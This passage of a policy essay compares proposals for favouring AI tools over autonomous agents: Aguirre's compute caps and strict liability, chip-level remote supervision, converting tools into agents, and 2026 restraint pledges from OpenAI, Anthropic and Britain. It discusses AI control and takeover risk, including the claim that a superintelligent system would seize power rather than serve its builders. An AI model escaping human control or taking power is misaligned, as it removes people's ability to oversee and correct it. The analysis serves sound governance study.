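The limits on computing are a backstop. Developers could use no more than 10²⁷ operations (single additions or multiplications) in total to produce a model and its output, and could run an AI system at no more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A computer running at the second limit would reach the first in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. If a larger model helped train a smaller one, Aguirre would count the larger model's computing toward the smaller model's total, so that a company couldn't avoid the limit by copying a big model's abilities into a small one.

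The speed limit could reduce the pressure to remove people from a process, because a company saves less time by leaving them out when AI works at a similar speed. By Aguirre's rough estimates, a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second to handle text at human speed, so the limit would let it run at least 10,000 times as fast as a person. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, probably needed about 10²⁰ to match people's speed on a set of puzzles, so the limit would have held it to roughly human speed on such problems. But newer models may need far less computation for the same work, and a company could still run many separate agents at once.

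Aguirre expects governments would have to tighten the limits over time. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 every year. If the same were true of the most capable AI, a model that needed 10²⁷ operations in 2025 would need about 6.4 × 10²⁵ three years later.

### How liability changes a company's choice

A limit on computing power stops companies from building some systems but doesn't reduce their incentive to build them. Aguirre's liability rules could change that incentive. Developers of systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous would pay for any harm even if nobody could prove they were at fault, and victims could claim the full amount from any company responsible. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could apply to be covered by the ordinary rules, under which victims normally have to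 prove fault.

In a hypothetical example, a company could earn $500 million a year from an agent or $300 million from a tool. The agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $30 billion of damage, which is an expected $300 million a year. If victims can prove fault only one time in ten, the company expects to pay $30 million a year, and the agent is more profitable. If the company has to pay every time, the agent's expected profit falls to $200 million, less than the tool's.

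The incentive fails if the company can't pay for all the damage. With assets of $10 billion, it could pay for only a third, so the agent would still bring in $400 million on average. Aguirre also worries that lawsuits would take years and end in fines too small to matter, so he would make executives personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and let judges order dangerous work to stop.

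He argues mainly that people with good tools could give up AGI and lose little. Doctors, chemists and other scientists would use better tools "to enormous gain", though cures for some diseases would take longer. He does not expect this to satisfy AI companies, since he thinks they want to capture a large share of the world's economic output by automating human work. Good tools would reduce what the public loses under a ban, and the ban would restrain the companies. A ban could also increase demand for tools, because companies that can't keep making models bigger would have more reason to build combinations of smaller systems that people can understand.

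| Proposal | What developers would build | What would hold agents back |
|---|---|---|
| Cyborgism | Tools for alignment researchers | Researchers' own restraint and secrecy |
| Defensive acceleration | Protection against attacks | Less fear of rivals, then liability or a pause |
| The Intelligence Curse | Tools that need a person | Less demand while people stay competitive, with some bans |
| AI for human reasoning | Help with facts and agreements | Agreements that people can verify |
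| Scientist AI | A system that explains and predicts | Persuading developers to choose it |
| Keep the Future Human | Powerful tools below the limits | Law |

Only Drago and Laine's argument depends heavily on tools making agents less profitable, and they expect this effect to be temporary. Defensive tools and tools for reasoning might reduce the pressure to build autonomous AI by making rivals less afraid of each other, but this would not affect the commercial reasons to build agents.

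### Turning a tool into an agent

Auto-GPT showed in 2023 how little software it takes to turn a language model into an agent. Aguirre acknowledges that a very general and capable system may be hard to keep from becoming autonomous, and that progress in any one of his three properties tends to bring progress in the others.

One of his replies is to count a system as passive only if its ability to act would stay very limited "even under modest modification". Most chat models sold today would fail this test, because a programmer can connect them to other software in an afternoon. The test closes the loophole, but many products that people use only as tools would lose the lighter rules.

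Developers could also make tools harder to convert into autonomous systems. Aguirre mentions training models with a poor ability to plan, or building systems that avoid questions about what to do. Both would make the tool less useful, because people often want that kind of advice. Scientist AI could be converted too. If it can predict the result of any action, a simple program could ask it about a thousand possible actions and carry out the one with the best predicted result. A company can watch for this pattern and refuse such requests while the model runs only on its own computers, but not after it publishes the model for anyone to download.

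The proposals conflict on how to treat capable models that anyone can download. Drago and Laine want such models because competition keeps prices low and prevents a few companies from controlling AI. Aguirre would give them no exemption from the safety rules, and would assume that people will remove any safeguard they can. Drago and Laine's approach would make it harder for a government to stop people from turning tools into agents, while Aguirre's would give officials more control.

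### Competitors and shared models

A company that sells only tools may lose customers to one that sells agents. States face similar competition, and Aguirre agrees that no company or government can easily stop alone. Under his plan, the United States would first ask companies to stay below the training limit and warn other countries that it may lift the pause if they don't do the same. An international agency would later oversee the limits. Chips would need regular permission from a remote supervisor to keep working on large computations. Aguirre thinks this is feasible because very few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines for producing them.

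Aguirre also argues that winning the race would be worthless, because a superintelligent system would take power rather than give it to the country that built it. A government that believed this would have little reason to race to superintelligence. It might still want better agents in the meantime, as armies do when they give drones autonomous navigation. Each improvement could bring an advantage until one made the system uncontrollable, and nobody knows which one that would be. His argument therefore weakens the case for building superintelligence more than the case for the improvements that lead to it.

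Drago and Laine object to plans that put one authority in charge of AI. They fear that whoever controls the technology would no longer need anyone else, and cite the Soviet Union as a case where supposedly temporary central control became permanent. Aguirre's system would give a government less power than it would have if it owned the AI, since the supervisor would see how much computing a company used but not its data or models, though officials could still decide whose chips keep running.

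Money spent on tools can also help develop agents if both use the same models. This risk depends on the tool. A wastewater test that detects new viruses adds almost nothing to the development of agents, while a better general assistant may need little more work to become a better agent. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold took about one hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4, so even very capable AI can be very different from a general model. Funders who want to avoid speeding up agents could pay for narrow tools and interfaces, and leave companies to improve general models, which they would do anyway. The tools would be less useful in some fields, because a general assistant can often do what several narrow ones can't.

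### Altman's tools and limits

OpenAI began to describe its products in similar terms in 2026. In May, Altman wrote that the company wanted tools to elevate people, not "entities to replace them", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*. Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot* reports that in 2014, by contrast, he warned of "a new idle class" and explored a universal basic income as a remedy.

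The plan Altman and Pachocki published in June shows what Altman may mean by a tool. They want everyone to have a "personal AGI", and expect AI systems to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, alongside its staff. One of their reasons is that alignment is a hard research problem, which Kees and Janus also had in mind when they chose to avoid automated researchers. In Altman and Pachocki's account, people's long-term role is to decide "what is worth doing". Deciding that and leaving the rest to AI is delegation, so the word "tool" in OpenAI's statements can include an agent. The May statement is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI wants less autonomous AI.

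On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as a reason both for these limits and for continuing to build AI. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't specify the first limit, who would check that companies comply, or any penalty. They do say that companies need shared rules so that careful ones don't fall behind, and that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

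Under this proposal, augmenting people could permit more capable AI, whatever its effect on demand. Altman wrote that the limits could rise "as human capabilities grow", in a statement quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. For example, if the rule let AI exceed human ability by 20 points on some scale, augmentation that raised people from 100 to 110 would raise the limit from 120 to 130. The rule would become circular if regulators measured people's ability while they were using AI, since a better assistant would raise the limit on the model behind it.

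Altman and Brockman suggest measuring AI by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words. Perplexity covers part of what Aguirre calls intelligence and generality, but it leaves out autonomy. A model has the same perplexity whether it answers questions in a chat window or works all night on a company's software. A limit on perplexity alone would restrict powerful tools and powerful agents equally, so it would give companies no reason to prefer tools.

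Anthropic announced its own restraints on the same day. Landymore reports that Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development and delayed work on Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If each model took 90 days and depended on the one before, that would lengthen the cycle by about 16%. The wait would give people more time to check each model, but the model could still do the same research afterwards.

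### Britain's call for human control

Also on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham is most concerned about AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact" with four aims:

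1. AI does what people want, and they can see when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham did not ask developers to build tools instead of agents. An agent that worked alone for a week could meet the first aim if somebody could notice a problem and stop it. Such rules would exclude some agents and make the others easier to trust, so a hospital or bank that had avoided agents might start to buy them. The rules would reduce the pressure to build autonomous AI only if developers spent more on meeting them than they earned from the extra trust.

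The government is also paying for defence, much as Buterin proposed. The Prime Minister's Office says the latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham pointed to a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that was fast enough to suggest the attackers had used AI. If attacks keep getting faster, some of the new defences will have to act before a person can approve the response.
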